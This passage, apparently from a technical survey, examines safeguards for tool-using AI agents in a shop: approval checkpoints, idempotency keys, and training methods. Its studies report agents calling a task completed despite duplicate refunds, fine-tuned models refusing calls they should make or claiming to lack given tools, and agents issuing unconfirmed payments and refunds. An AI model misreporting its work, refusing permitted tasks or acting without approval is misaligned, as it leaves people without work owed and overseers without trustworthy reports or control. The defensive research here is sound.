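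Reading the probes took 1.6 milliseconds per request, while the pushes made generation about a fifth slower in the prototype. The method needs access to the model's internals. All the intervention results come from models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning alone brought over-calls below 2% in Qwen3-4B, so the method would mainly have to prevent skips in that model.

### A checkpoint before the action

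A harness can stop a bad call without any information about the model's internals. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next call, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific next step. The paper distinguishes three gaps that should trigger this pause.

| Gap | Example in the shop | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
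| Specification | The customer hasn't said which order to refund | The agent asks for the order number and nothing else |
| Verification | The agent can't tell whether a refund went through | It makes one limited check, then hands over to a person if that fails |
| Authority | Nobody has approved this particular payment | It states the order and amount and asks for approval |

The checkpoint runs between the model's request and the tool. It first confirms that all required fields are present. If an action needs verification, it checks the state of the system up to five times at half-second intervals. To check authority, a separate model, GPT-4o, classifies whether the user has approved the action, based on the conversation. This handles natural phrasing better than a search for words such as "yes" or "confirm", which would miss "go ahead". GPT-4o doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so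 a hostile text would have to mislead both models separately.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checkpoint on 144 simulated scenarios in staff administration and server management. The agent should stop in the 120 hazardous scenarios, and the user has clearly authorised the action in the other 24. The table shows five of the seven models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios that ended in a block or warning, then the share of authorised requests completed.

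| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The safety gain is convincing for these scenarios, but the checkpoint probably didn't cause the gain in completed requests. GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorised requests with the policy in its prompt and 22 with the checkpoint. A checkpoint that only blocks calls can't make a model attempt more of them. The checkpoint condition also had an extra instruction to proceed if the user had already approved the action: "Do not ask for confirmation again." A fair comparison would have included that instruction in both prompts. The instruction can't explain the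 safety gain, because it encourages the agent to act.

Llama 3.1 8B completed 18 authorised requests with the checkpoint, down from 22 with no policy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say the checkpoint missed some hazardous cases because the agents stopped on their own without calling a tool, so many of those cases may have been harmless. The 144 scenarios are variations on only 24 written by people, so the percentages are less certain than they appear.

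Somebody has to specify the required fields, the approval rule and the state to verify for every tool. That is manageable for the shop's three tools, but hundreds of tools would require experts who can decide what each action needs. Checking only that a field is present would let through an order number the model invented, so the shop should also compare the number with the customer's own orders.

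### Confirmation, simulation, undo and keys

Other safeguards for commit actions catch different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | A refund for the wrong order | Mistakes the user doesn't notice | An interruption for each action |
| Simulation | Mistakes that appear in a trial run | Differences between the trial and the real system | Building a realistic copy |
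| Reversible actions | Lasting loss from a mistake found in time | Harm done before anyone reverses it | A delay or a second, corrective action |
| A key for each action | Paying the same refund twice after a retry | A refund that was wrong the first time | Support from the service that pays |

Confirmation works best when the request includes the order and amount, and when users see few enough requests to read them. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it run without approving each step. Simulation has so far been used mainly to test agents before release. ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate the tools, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that even the safest agent it tested failed 23.9% of the time. Undo works for a refund that the shop holds for an hour, but not for an email that the customer has already read.

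An idempotency key stops a retried request from taking effect twice, a problem the other three remedies handle badly. Suppose `issue_refund` pays $64 but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees a timeout and tries again. If both requests carry the same key, such as `refund-8841`, the payment service recognises the second one and returns the original result without paying again.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models for duplicated actions across 25,930 runs in six simulated services. At first, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Li then added keys to every action that would otherwise repeat. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action.

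| What went wrong | Keys on a few actions | Keys on all such actions |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the agent saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded but the agent saw a server error | 21% | 6% |
| The agent saw a timeout while the request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Careful checking fails in the third case because the agent correctly finds no refund and sends another, and then both go through. Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and known. When Li varied the delay from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that allowed an hour for the original request avoided duplicates and finished the task in 84% of runs, which took 50 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached keys instead, the success rate was 94% and the average time was 1.5 minutes.

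The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it on the second, for instance by adding `-retry1`. The harness should create the key and reuse it for every attempt at the same refund. In Li's tests, having the harness automatically retry failed calls alone cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents are unlikely to tell the user about a duplicate, because they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

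### Training on near misses

Developers can also fine-tune a model to recognize when not to call a tool, but this can easily teach it to refuse calls it should make. *Small agents should know what their tools do* first trained Qwen3-4B on public examples of tool use that included standard refusals. The model then made no call on 374 of 400 simple BFCL requests that each needed one, often saying that it lacked access to the tool it had just been given. Removing the examples with refusals restored its calls but lowered its irrelevance score.

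The researchers suspected that the remaining examples never showed a near miss, where a tool matches the topic of a request but can't fulfil it. When asked for an external rate of return, one fine-tuned model called a tool that calculates an internal rate of return. To create near misses, the researchers took requests from public data and replaced the right tools with others on a similar topic. The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and the researchers used 1,500 of its replies as training examples.

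| Training of Qwen3-4B | Irrelevance score | Success with unseen shopping tools | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Cleaned examples | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Cleaned examples, some for a missing tool | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
| Cleaned examples, with near misses | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

Adding near misses to the training data restored the irrelevance score to the original model's level, within the margin of error, but no higher. This is unsurprising, since the original model supplied all the examples of declining. With shopping tools it had never seen in training, the new model was much more likely to make purchases and refunds without asking. It succeeded on only 5% of refunds for delivered orders, compared with 86% after training on the cleaned examples alone. The researchers suggest that the model had learned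 to choose more sharply between calling a tool and declining, but had become less likely to take the step between them, asking the user to confirm.

Training on examples of what not to do didn't solve the problem. One method that contrasts good and bad actions reduced unconfirmed actions to 5, but success with the shopping tools fell by 16.6 points compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Writing each tool's effect, such as "destructive", into its description and varying the tools' names reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19. Each basic fine-tuning run took about ten hours on a single graphics processor, so for a small model, testing what else the training has changed takes more work than the training itself.

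### Rewarding the right decision

Reinforcement learning can reward a decision directly, as when Trinh and colleagues rewarded relevant questions. More often, it rewards only the outcome, and the model must learn from that when to wait.

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to BFCL's multi-turn conversations, which include requests with a missing tool or argument. The model earns a reward of 1 if it makes all the required calls and the final state is correct, and 0 otherwise. The standard algorithm has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that task. Zhong and colleagues therefore first train the model on successful and failed runs, labelled by outcome. During reinforcement learning they request both outcomes so that the attempts differ, and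 afterwards they always request success.

The published percentages fit a test of 80 conversations, which gives these counts for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Missing tool (17) | Missing argument (22) | All conversations (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 6 | 11 | 39 |
| RC-GRPO | 15 | 18 | 68 |

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 49 of the 80, but Qwen had been trained on solutions from the same benchmark. The gain was also much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, from 28 to 39.

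These scores don't show that Qwen learned to ask questions. The model can lose its reward for a guess that changes the database, which should encourage restraint, but the reward doesn't distinguish a useful question from silence. Developers who want an agent to ask questions would have to reward them explicitly, as Trinh and colleagues did, and then test the agent with tools it wasn't trained on.

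### Which gains hold on new tools and stronger models

Asking for confirmation is the clearest example of a habit that does not carry over to new tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuning on office tools increased unconfirmed actions with shopping tools in all four models tested, none larger than four billion parameters. But Qwen3-4B completed more shopping tasks after training on the cleaned examples, and used about a third as many output tokens. Ke and colleagues' push away from calling tools also carried over to a different benchmark without adjustment. It cut needless calls by 18.5 points more than a random push, though accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

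A rule in the harness applies to whatever tool the developer attaches it to, so it doesn't have to generalise in this way. The shop can require a key and an approved amount for every payment tool, including any it adds later. But someone has to recognise the new tool as a payment tool and write the rule.

Stronger models reduce the need for some safeguards. Li found that when an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. The leading models usually checked whether the action had succeeded before deciding whether to repeat it, so a harness that forces them to check would add little. Masking also adds little once a model writes valid calls, and a separate evaluator becomes less useful as models improve.

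Even stronger models still need idempotency keys. When the network delivered a request twice, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each duplicated the action in 74% of runs, about the same as the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini. Better judgement doesn't help here because the agent sees only an ordinary success message. When a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of runs, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, but a shop still couldn't accept double refunds in a quarter of such cases.

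Limits on turns and spending also stay useful, because they cap the damage from a failure nobody predicted. After each upgrade, the shop should retest safeguards that depend on the model's weaknesses, such as approval prompts and a guard model. Without a policy, Llama 3.1 8B blocked too little and Claude Opus 4.6 refused too much, so a guard tuned for one could be wrong for the other.
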